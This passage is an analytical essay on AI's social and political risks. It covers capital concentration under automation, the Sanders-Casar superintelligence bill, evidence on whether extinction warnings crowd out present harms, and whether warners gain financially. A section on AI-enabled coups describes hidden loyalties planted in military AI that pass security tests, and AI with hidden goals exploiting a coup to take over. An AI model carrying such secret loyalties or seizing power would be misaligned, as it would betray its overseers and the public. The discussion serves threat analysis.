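Trammell and Patel use this reasoning to revive an argument by the economist Thomas Piketty. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), he claimed that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute heavily or a shock such as a war destroys fortunes. His reason was that the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because production needed both capital and labour, so wages rose and returns on capital fell as the rich accumulated more of it. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

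Full automation would remove that correction, and almost all income would go to the owners of capital. Trammell and Patel measure the effect with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from wealth and everyone owned the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. No country on record has had an income Gini above 0.63.

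The real figure might be even higher, because rich and poor people own different kinds of assets. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, usually a home, and a cheap house in Kansas City can't help run a robot factory. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no stocks. Private companies, which small investors mostly can't buy into, hold 19 percent of American corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000.

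Small differences in returns would also compound. If one family has ten times as much wealth as another and earns 7 percent a year while the other earns 5 percent, it will have about 26 times as much after 50 years. Poor countries would suffer too. They have been catching up by giving their underused workers better equipment, but having many workers would no longer be an advantage once machines did all the work.

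Trammell and Patel conclude that a global and steeply progressive tax on capital or its income is essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme, unless the rich become unusually generous. The tax would have to be global because owners could otherwise move their capital. If an investment returns 5 percent a year, an annual tax of 2 percent of its value takes 40 percent of the income, which gives owners enough reason to build their next data centre in another country.

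Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes the claims that labour's share will fall to zero and that this tax is nearly the only remedy. He also complains that the debate conflates several separate questions, such as how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. Wear matters a good deal for AI. If owners receive $83 of every $100 but must spend $33 replacing old chips, they keep $50 while workers get $17, so the owners' share of the remaining $67 is about 75 percent.

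When *s* is 2, more capital raises wages, so workers would bear part of a tax that discourages investment. This objection doesn't apply when machines are perfect substitutes for workers, because wages then don't depend on the amount of capital. The tax is therefore easier to justify in the extreme case that Trammell and Patel have in mind than before it is reached.

Zvi Mowshowitz complains more generally in *Dos Capital* that people who argue about the economics of AI often rely on unstated assumptions that may be absurd. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology writer Ben Thompson sees a contradiction in one such assumption, that AI will be able to do everything but property laws will stay the same. He considers an AI doomsday more likely than a world in which a few people hoard all the capital, and he expects people to find new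 kinds of valuable work, as they did when farming stopped employing most of them.

His point about property is the stronger one. A deed to a robot factory has value only if somebody will enforce it, and in a fully automated world the police would also be machines. The owners could keep their fortunes only if those machines kept obeying the law. So the future Trammell and Patel describe requires that somebody has already solved the problem of losing control of AI, and that no government or rival owner uses obedient machines to take the factory.

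Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution also carries a political risk, because the state gains economic power over people if most of them live on its payments. A family whose only income is $40,000 a year from the government will think carefully before joining a protest against it. Giving people shares in AI companies would make them less dependent on each year's budget, but a government that no longer needed its citizens could take the shares back.

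### Coups with fewer people

A coup could concentrate power much faster than saving and investment could. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They mean systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. In a summary with the same title, they name heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects as the most likely plotters.

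Today, anyone plotting a coup needs other people, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plot. If a coup requires 500 officers and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the plot has less than a 1 percent chance of staying secret. If ten people could carry it out with an army of obedient machines, that chance would be about 90 percent.

Davidson and colleagues describe several ways to get such an army. A president could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into military robots that then pass the army's security tests. Or a few officials could have exclusive access to AI that is better than anyone else at planning, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gain power until they were ready to act.

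This is a forecast about much more capable systems, since no army can yet do without people. But the logic is sound, and better control of AI would make this danger worse. If researchers taught machines to follow every instruction, they would solve one problem, but the machines would also obey someone plotting to seize power. The Nation's objection about obedient AI applies here too, on a larger scale than with Lavender.

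A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust the AI with that power and can't easily use people to keep it in check. If the AI systems had hidden goals, the coup would make it very easy for them to take over. Someone who worries only about AI taking over therefore still has a reason to worry about people using AI to seize power.

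### How far the term can stretch

If every harm that weakens an institution counts as a step towards catastrophe, then biased hiring software, unreliable chatbots and nearly everything else that AI does badly are existential risks, and the term no longer helps anyone decide what to do first. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is especially open to this objection, although she limits the hypothesis to social risks that are "critically significant".

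A useful test of these harms is whether they are permanent. If landlords use pricing software to raise rents by 10 percent, many people suffer, but the next parliament can ban the software. If a government has an automated army and doesn't depend on taxes, voters may never get another chance to correct anything. Most of the harms Acemoglu fears from a few powerful companies fall between these cases, because elected governments could still break the companies up, though this may get harder each year.

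Even permanent rule by a few people may not count as a catastrophic AI risk. Catastrophic AI risk includes a permanent loss of human control over the future, but these rulers would be human, so their rule qualifies only if "human control" means control by people in general. The future that Kulveit and colleagues describe qualifies under either meaning, because power passes to AI systems.

They also suggest checking whether this is happening by measuring AI's share of national income separately from those of labour and other capital, and by tracking how many major business decisions AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised. American workers have received around 60 percent of national income for over a century. If that share hardly moved while AI took over much of the country's work, the economic half of the argument would look doubtful.

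### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed legislation to address both the concentrated control of AI and rogue AI. Casar warned of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI", and the announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, calls the targets "AI oligarchs". When Sanders announced the plan on 3 September 2026, he became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

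Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of artificial superintelligence within three weeks. Their early summary, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which might have included some chatbots already on sale. The version they introduced on 23 and 24 September covers only systems that exceed human abilities across most fields or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

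The bill would ban such systems permanently and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also pause work on less powerful but still advanced systems, which the House version generally defines as those trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or release one that was not already out, until the department had staff and safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

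The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill and that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. In November the Democrats won both chambers. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original House sponsors, wanted a pause and a ban at the top of the party's agenda from the first day. But *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) notes that moderate Democrats may not support it.

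Neither chamber has passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Sanders plans to reintroduce it then, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). Even if both chambers passed it, the bill would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. His administration has ruled out mandatory licensing of new models. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring thinks some AI laws could pass but calls their scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

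Voters were unhappy with the industry. They approved 46 of 47 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). This is only weak evidence that they support a ban on superintelligence, since people also oppose data centres because they worry about their electricity bills and water supply.

The bill would do more about future power than about present wealth, since the sponsors' list of its main terms includes no tax on AI profits. During the pause, the leading companies could apparently keep selling models they had already released, while a newcomer could not train a rival of the same size. Free-market critics similarly object that Amodei's plan would protect leading companies from competition, though Sanders and Casar are very unlikely to want that.

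### Central control or wide access

According to Wilkins, the bill would also require AI companies to give the new department's secretary complete access to their computers and buildings. This would help inspectors find a dangerous system, but it would also let one presidential appointee see inside every frontier developer, and Davidson and colleagues count heads of state among the most likely plotters. Every remedy of this kind involves the same conflict.

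A government that mainly fears misuse will want a few closely supervised companies to hold the most powerful AI. Spreading it more widely would stop those companies or their supervisors from dominating everyone else, but it would also give more criminals access to it. Suppose five companies hold a dangerous system, and each company's leaders have a 1 percent chance of abusing it each year. The chance of at least one abuse is about 5 percent a year. If 10,000 groups hold the system and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of abusing it, the total is almost 10 percent. But limiting the system to five companies isn't necessarily safer, because a criminal group might cause a terrible accident or attack, while a company or a president might take permanent control of a country.

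Wide access has another advantage that the calculation leaves out: it also equips defenders. Hugging Face, for example, turned to an open-weight model after the July attack. But *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that as hacking abilities like those of Claude Mythos spread to other companies and eventually to open models, smaller groups will be able to cause serious political disruption. A small group that can shut down the right systems on election day may not need overwhelming force. So wide access would not reliably prevent coups either.

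Davidson and colleagues recommend a middle course in which several separate institutions have access to frontier systems, outside auditors look for secret loyalties, and governments buy critical AI from more than one independent supplier. If an army bought its drone software in equal parts from three companies, a secret loyalty in one product would compromise only a third of the drones. But each additional supplier also reduces safety, since it is another place from which thieves could steal a dangerous model and another company in the race.

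It also protects a country better from a disloyal supplier than from a disloyal president, who could lawfully command all three fleets. To guard against such a president, the machines would have to refuse some orders, such as an order to fire on members of parliament. Safety researchers will be wary of that, because they want AI that people can always correct. A legislature could write the list of forbidden orders in public and let courts review it, much as democracies already limit the orders officers may give soldiers.

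## Does talk of catastrophe crowd out attention to present harms?

The crowding-out claim is that warnings of catastrophe divert attention or money from present harms. For example, a parliament that spent weeks listing orders for military machines to refuse could have spent that time on low pay or biased hiring software.

Testing the claim requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the warnings. Suppose newspapers run 100 articles on biased software one month and 120 the next, after a wave of warnings about extinction. If they would otherwise have run 150, the warnings reduced coverage by 30 articles. If they would otherwise have run 90, the warnings added 30. Most of the evidence consists of before-and-after figures like the 100 and the 120, and people on both sides have interpreted it as support for what they already believed.

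### The argument in steps

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the newspaper versions of this charge into a formal argument. It starts from four supposed effects of talk about extinction: it increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about systems that do not exist yet. The next step is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

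Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm about catastrophe, and they point out that some of the money could pay for work on present harms. They make a similar argument about executives, who also dominated debates on tobacco and energy, usually by playing the risks down. Executives who lobby for self-regulation may well draw attention away from current harms, but they would have the money and contacts to do so even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

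The authors concede more about companies, which they say could cause "some distraction" by talking in the abstract about future systems and playing down what their products do now. They doubt that companies do this consistently, and mention that Google's chief executive called the biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's image generator unacceptable. The example is weak, because a company in the middle of a scandal has little choice about what to discuss.

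On politicians, they cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. This evidence is weaker now that California has passed SB 53, its law for frontier developers, which shows that politicians there can be persuaded to legislate about future dangers. The law's passage doesn't show whether they neglected anything else as a result.

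Swoboda and colleagues also deny that distraction follows from the four effects, because attention to one risk does not always reduce attention to another. They admit some conflicts. For instance, a researcher who worries about bias may want to clean training data, while one who worries about extinction may think this achieves little.

Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. That is a reason to check the paper's reasoning, which mostly holds up. The larger problem is that its four effects leave out the simplest way crowding out could happen, which is that the two concerns compete for a foundation's fixed budget, a committee's limited time and space on a newspaper's front page.

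Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) write in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that many researchers who study bias and discrimination believe those who fear extinction have been better at recruiting students, getting sympathetic people into influential jobs and shaping how governments respond. Those who fear extinction sometimes deny this imbalance. The legal scholar Kolt (2024) claims nearly the opposite, that well-documented harms already receive significant resources while far less goes to larger dangers, such as those to critical infrastructure and democratic institutions. Both complaints could be partly right, because work on present harms could have most of the money and still be losing some of it to newer work on catastrophe.

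Some people who fear extinction from AI think their own side can draw attention away from present harms. In The Boston Globe's *AI's future worries us. So does AI's present* (2023), research fellows at the Center for AI Safety, which had just published the statement on extinction, complained that people too often presented future risks as if they trumped present ones. They wanted both regulated. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to a Nature editorial against "doomsday" talk by asking why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. That is a good reply to someone who says the two concerns are incompatible, but it does not show whether editors and senators with limited time will attend to both.

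### What people thought after reading the headlines

Experiments can show what would have happened without a warning, because people are randomly assigned to see one or not. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

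One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each possible outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed their ratings.

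| What participants rated | Scale | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | February | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
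| | 1–10 | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four P values would fall below 0.05 by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the table gives P values adjusted for the number of tests.

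The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently make people care less about present harms. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm went up, though only one increase was statistically clear. In every group, people also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, when people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they occurred. This is the effect critics fear, and it only narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. It did not recur in June. The June figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. But all the June participants were American and half of the May participants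 were British, so there may still be a real effect among Britons.

Hoes was cautious about the result, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The paper prompted Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had once made the distraction argument, to say publicly that he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

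The experiments tested opinions after a few minutes' reading, so they cannot show the effect of seeing such headlines every day for two months. Participants could also rate extinction an eight and job losses a nine without having to choose between them. An editor has to choose what leads the front page. If she picks extinction, readers may never see the article on hiring software, an effect the experiments did not test. Legislators and foundations face similar choices because their time and money are limited.

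They also offer little evidence about concern for inequality outside AI. Hoes and Gilardi asked how important people found other societal issues, but their article focuses on the ratings of AI. Someone could worry as much as before about AI taking jobs and still think less about tax or monopoly.

### The record from 2023

Much of Swoboda and colleagues' non-experimental evidence dates from 2023, when warnings of extinction first became regular news. It covers government policy, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants, and includes a comparison with environmentalism.

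The policy evidence is mixed. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order on AI that addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. But at the AI Safety Summit in Britain that November, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organizers said other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. The summit's agenda is the clearest sign of crowding out in the record from that year, although a summit is a natural place to discuss dangers that no country can handle alone.

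Google searches for algorithmic bias and for copyright both rose after the spring of 2023, but this proves little because interest in AI was rising in general. In a simple statistical model that tried to account for the general rise, more searches about extinction were associated with somewhat fewer about copyright and slightly more about algorithmic bias, though the increase for algorithmic bias was too small to distinguish from zero. Even the copyright result is hard to interpret, because people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

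Critics such as Meredith Whittaker, Emily Bender and Narayanan gained Twitter followers unusually fast during or soon after that spring's warnings. Reporters covering a warning usually want to quote a critic, so the warnings may have given these critics a larger audience, even if that audience mostly heard them talk about extinction.

The grants are more persuasive because they involve real money. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, raising its annual support from $114,000 to about $443,000. Ford's support for Timnit Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over how many years. But foundations can take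 many months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have been under way before the alarm began. Grants from 2025 and 2026 would be a much better test.

The comparison with environmentalism is the weakest evidence. Air pollution causes a smaller share of deaths worldwide than it did three decades ago, even though campaigners warned about climate change throughout that time. But rich countries had largely brought air pollution under control before they took up climate change, so the two causes competed less than they might have.

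### What newspapers cover

Several teams have since counted news articles, though *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that large-scale research on how people discuss AI is still scarce. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used a language model to identify articles describing harm from AI and sort the harms by type. Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common overall. In the United States, left-leaning outlets wrote most about these risks, while right-leaning outlets wrote most about criminals and other malicious users.

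Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 31,252 of 178,172 articles, partly because many of the others were behind paywalls, so their sample may not represent the newspapers that legislators and their staff read.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) measured attention to existential risks more directly and found that they made up no more than 9 percent of any region's coverage of AI's harms. In one region, the figure was 6.7 percent, compared with 50.9 percent for risks to society and 32.9 percent for legal risks and risks to people's rights.

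These figures rule out that extinction had displaced all other coverage by late 2024. They cannot exclude a smaller effect, because the 9 percent of coverage might all have replaced stories on bias, or all have been additional. Swedish evidence helps a little because it follows coverage over time. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) examined articles from the period around ChatGPT's release and found that those about short-term risks, such as racial bias in police facial recognition, increased more than those about long-term risks. Most articles made no argument about risk.

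All of these counts end before Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, which greatly increased coverage. According to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*, his post passed 170 million views, he gave interviews to CNN, CBS and Fox News, and the celebrity news site TMZ asked the actor Matt Damon about human extinction. Other employees had resigned with similar warnings and received far less attention. William Saunders told a Senate committee in 2024 why he had left OpenAI, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, saying that the world was in peril.

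In Normal Tech's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor criticize the media for this, arguing that news organizations favour stories about extinction over better-grounded concerns. Their main example is the hacking by AI agents that summer, which drew "a smattering of headlines", orders of magnitude fewer than Coxon did.

The comparison shows that editors and readers find extinction more gripping than hacking, but it is poor evidence of crowding out. The attack on Hugging Face became public in July and had already failed to get much attention by the time Coxon resigned in September, so his warning cannot have caused the neglect. Normal Tech itself gives more ordinary reasons for it: hacks are in the news every day, and this one did no known harm to ordinary people. If anything, Coxon's resignation probably brought the attack more attention,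 since Amodei and others cited the attack in the argument that followed.

Normal Tech makes a more useful distinction between being concerned about AI and thinking it matters more than other issues. The Nation quotes the data scientist David Shor's finding that 64 percent of voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Yet in Gallup polls only about half a percent of people name AI or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, so fear of AI can hardly have displaced the cost of living or inequality as a top concern for most voters. These polls can't rule out such an effect on legislators and editors, because a few hundred people decide what they work on.

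### Laws and lobbying

Policymakers can stop paying attention to present harms for reasons unrelated to fears of extinction. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, including its provisions on bias and job displacement. Trump has called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, so those fears can't explain his decision.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, has criticized talk of extinction from AI. When its directors, Kak and Myers-West, opposed a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, they said that states had passed or were considering targeted rules against plainly unsafe uses of AI, with support from both parties. They blamed "armies of Big Tech lobbyists" for weakening those rules. On their account, lobbying is a greater obstacle to protecting workers from bad software than AI safety research is.

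Some legislators also share the critics' objection. In 2024 a House of Lords committee said fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee did not rule out catastrophic risks, but it considered them less likely than cyberattacks or disinformation.

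Warnings of extinction may even help campaigns about present harms. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* reports that politicians responded to the September warnings by calling for hearings and pauses, and says that some data centres could well be halted as a result. That would give people who oppose a data centre near their homes what they want, even if they think talk of extinction is nonsense. Bristow and colleagues find that the two groups of researchers support many of the same policies, partly because neither trusts companies to police themselves.

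The two concerns could still conflict in a political bargain. Suppose senators agree to pass a strict law on frontier models only in return for a ban on state AI laws, including those on hiring software. Workers would lose protection as part of a deal to prevent catastrophe, even if every senator had thought carefully about both subjects.

### Mollick's complaint

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made the same complaint in a November 2026 interview, *Wharton's Mollick* (Mills, 2026). He said that "obviously" people should worry about the apocalypse, but that the focus on existential risk was "stealing all the attention" from a thousand other things that were already going to happen. He wanted governments to encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them. He also wanted more discussion of AI's damage to schools, its potential as a tutor, and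 its uses in health care.

Talk of catastrophe has not literally crowded out attention to present harms, as the September reporting on AI's military errors shows. The interview illustrates both sides. Mills began with extinction, although Mollick had written a general guide to living with AI, and Axios put "doom" in the headline. But most of the conversation was about jobs, managers and how Mollick used AI himself.

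A more modest version of Mollick's complaint could well be right. Nearly all the evidence against crowding out comes from before September 2026, when the warnings were much less prominent, and Hoes and Gilardi did not test the effect of anything like two months of constant coverage. Mollick was also talking about solutions that nobody had time to discuss, and opinion surveys would not detect that loss.

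He also complained that discussion of AI is "all tech people talk" and seldom includes workers or their managers. That could continue even if everyone stopped mentioning extinction, because reporters could keep interviewing the same executives about their next product.

### A study that could settle it

Coxon's resignation gives researchers a good chance to measure the effect of a sudden rise in warnings. He chose the date himself, and there is no other obvious reason for coverage of biased software or low pay to have changed that week.

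Researchers could take a fixed set of newspapers and broadcasters, including paywalled ones, and sort their articles from January 2026 to the end of 2027 using Allaham and colleagues' method. They should also count articles on inequality and monopoly that do not mention AI. They would need to look at the number of articles as well as the shares. If a newspaper goes from 100 articles on present harms and 10 on extinction to 120 and 80, the share on present harms falls from 91 to 60 percent, even though the newspaper published 20 more of them.

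To estimate what would have happened otherwise, researchers could compare outlets that gave Coxon a lot of space with outlets that gave him little. Suppose both groups ran 50 articles a month on present harms until September, and then the first group ran 40 and the second 48. The second group's drop of two would reflect things that affected everyone, such as the November elections. The first group's drop was eight articles larger, and that difference would be the estimated effect of the extinction coverage. This works only if the two groups had followed the same trend before September. It would also miss any effect that reached every outlet equally.

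Committee agendas are harder to use. The House of Representatives began a seven-week recess soon after Coxon's post, so a simple count would show a sharp drop in hearings on every subject. In January 2027 Democrats will take control of Congress, and the new committee chairs will have their own priorities. State legislatures where the same party stays in charge would be easier to study, as long as researchers compare each session with the same months of earlier years.

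The best evidence about committees might come from the staff who plan their hearings. Researchers could ask them for draft schedules from the summer of 2026 and find out which hearings never took place and what replaced them. They could also compare the applications that each foundation rejected before and after September. If a hearing on superintelligence had replaced one on hiring software, that would be a far more direct sign of crowding out than any change in search traffic. The study should run for at least a year, because a news organization that neglected wages for two weeks in September might have hired three more reporters to cover AI by the next summer.

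## Do those who warn gain by warning?

Even if warnings of catastrophe leave newspapers plenty of room for other subjects, they could still make the people who give them richer. In November 2026, two months after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic sold shares in the largest stock market listing on record. The cover claim is that warnings serve to bring in such money, or to win rules that keep competitors out.

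### How much a motive matters

A locksmith who tells you that your lock is easy to pick may just want to sell you a better one. His motive matters a great deal if you have only his word, but it no longer matters once you have seen him pick the lock in ten seconds.

Readers can examine some of the evidence about AI for themselves. Anyone can read what METR and Redwood Research found about the attack on Hugging Face, whatever they think of OpenAI. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent depends more on trusting his judgment. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists hardly asked where such estimates came from and assumed that the people who build the technology must know best.

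Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that AI is seriously dangerous. An engineer with nothing to gain has a 60 percent chance of warning you if it is, and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. If she warns you, your estimate should rise to 25 percent. Now suppose a salesman profits from fear and has a 60 percent chance of warning you whether or not AI is dangerous. His warning should neither raise nor lower your estimate, which should stay at 10 percent.

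### What each explanation predicts

If the warnings are a cover, people in the industry should behave differently than they would if they believed what they said.

| | If the warnings are a cover | If the speakers believe them |
|---|---|---|
| When the warnings began | Once the speaker had a company to promote | Possibly years earlier |
| Who gives them | Mostly people with money in AI | Also outsiders, and people who lose money by speaking |
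| What companies lobby for | Rules that hurt rivals more, or no rules at all | Rules that also restrict themselves |
| When safety becomes expensive | Work goes on as before | Companies accept some delays and cancel some products |
| Who keeps building AI | Almost everyone | Some stop, while others carry on because they trust their rivals even less |

The claim that AI companies warn of danger as a cover for their own interests has two versions, which predict opposite lobbying. In one, companies exaggerate the danger to get strict rules that small competitors cannot afford. In the other, they talk about danger to seem responsible or to impress investors, and then oppose every actual law. If critics accept both kinds of lobbying as proof, they cannot use lobbying to test the claim.

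### Warnings older than the companies

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks the question is easy. He called the stories about a corporate plot "clearly false" on Astral Codex Ten in the autumn of 2026. His best evidence is how early the industry's leaders began to worry.

Amodei debated strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of extinction from AI, in a 62-page exchange dated October 2013. He did not work in technology at the time. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could be made to cooperate. He proposed something similar in September 2026. He could not have invented the idea to help Anthropic sell shares, because he raised it four years before the company existed.

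He also acted on it in 2017 by hiring Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested that AI companies form a coalition and eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, did not see how this would help the company beat its competitors and kept asking how to raise more money.

In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In the same text he asked governments to regulate it. He hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and he presumably later counted OpenAI among the good guys. A cynic could say that he wanted favourable rules from the start. Elon Musk said in 2014 that AI researchers were "summoning the demon", and soon afterwards agreed to donate $10 million to AI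 safety.

These records make it very unlikely that the three men made up their fears to sell a product. The records are weaker evidence about how the men use those fears now. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that people who feared unrestrained corporate AI founded both companies, and that market incentives then turned the companies into what their founders had feared. A founder could go through that change without ever lying if he concluded each time that the safest course was also the one that kept his company ahead.

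### People who lose money by speaking

Alexander also points to people who have no AI company to promote. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Yoshua Bengio turned to campaigning the same year. Alexander says neither belonged to a major AI company, though Hinton did until he resigned. He also cites the AI Impacts survey, in which most respondents were academics.

Outsiders like these give good reason to take the danger seriously even if every executive is a fraud. But they weaken the claim that the warnings are a cover less than Alexander suggests, because a fraudulent executive could still use an honest professor's warning, just as the bootleggers in Bruce Yandle's story benefit from the Baptists' sermons.

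Giving up money is better evidence, at least of sincerity. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions too when he left Anthropic. According to Townhall, he had worked there for no more than four months, so most of what he lost was presumably shares he would have earned by staying. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips that would make AI faster and cheaper.

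Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction, mostly through social pressure, but sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. He argues that a company would be unlikely to silence its employees on a subject it was using for marketing. This is a fair argument against the idea that companies want as much alarm as possible, but a weaker one against the suspicion that they want to control how the alarm is expressed. Even a company that advertises its concern for safety would rather have its chief executive decide what is said, particularly before it sells shares.

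### Who pays the people who warn

Some critics think the outsiders are less independent than they look. In a Townhall column produced with Claude, Erick Erickson says that the first three accounts to amplify Coxon's posts run groups funded through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund directs donations from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. In 2022 Coxon took a scholarship from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who has also invested in Anthropic and has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy.

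If these details are right, it is a mistake to count Coxon and the three groups as four unconnected voices. The donors may also gain if Anthropic does well. But the same ties would exist if everyone involved were sincere. A rich man who feared AI in 2021 might well have funded safety groups and invested in a new company that promised to be careful, and students with the same fear would have applied for his scholarships.

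The column treats the timing of the resignation as suspicious because the Wall Street Journal published its exclusive 18 minutes before Coxon posted. People who take a story to a newspaper often agree on a publication time, so the timing shows planning but not who planned it. The column also reports that 76 percent of a sample of 3,500 accounts that reposted Coxon were foreign. That figure means little without the foreign share for an ordinary viral post.

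### The share offering

Anthropic's founders have a lot to gain from investors' good opinion. The company priced its shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls a record. The shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year*, Amodei owns or controls 245 million shares. They were worth about $20 billion at the offering price and $27 billion at the opening price.

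Kinzinger argues that frightening predictions help attract this money. In his view, when Altman warned that AI would eliminate huge amounts of human work, he was also telling investors that they could not risk missing the boom. The Contrarian suggests that a slowdown might give some companies more time to increase their profits before a share offering.
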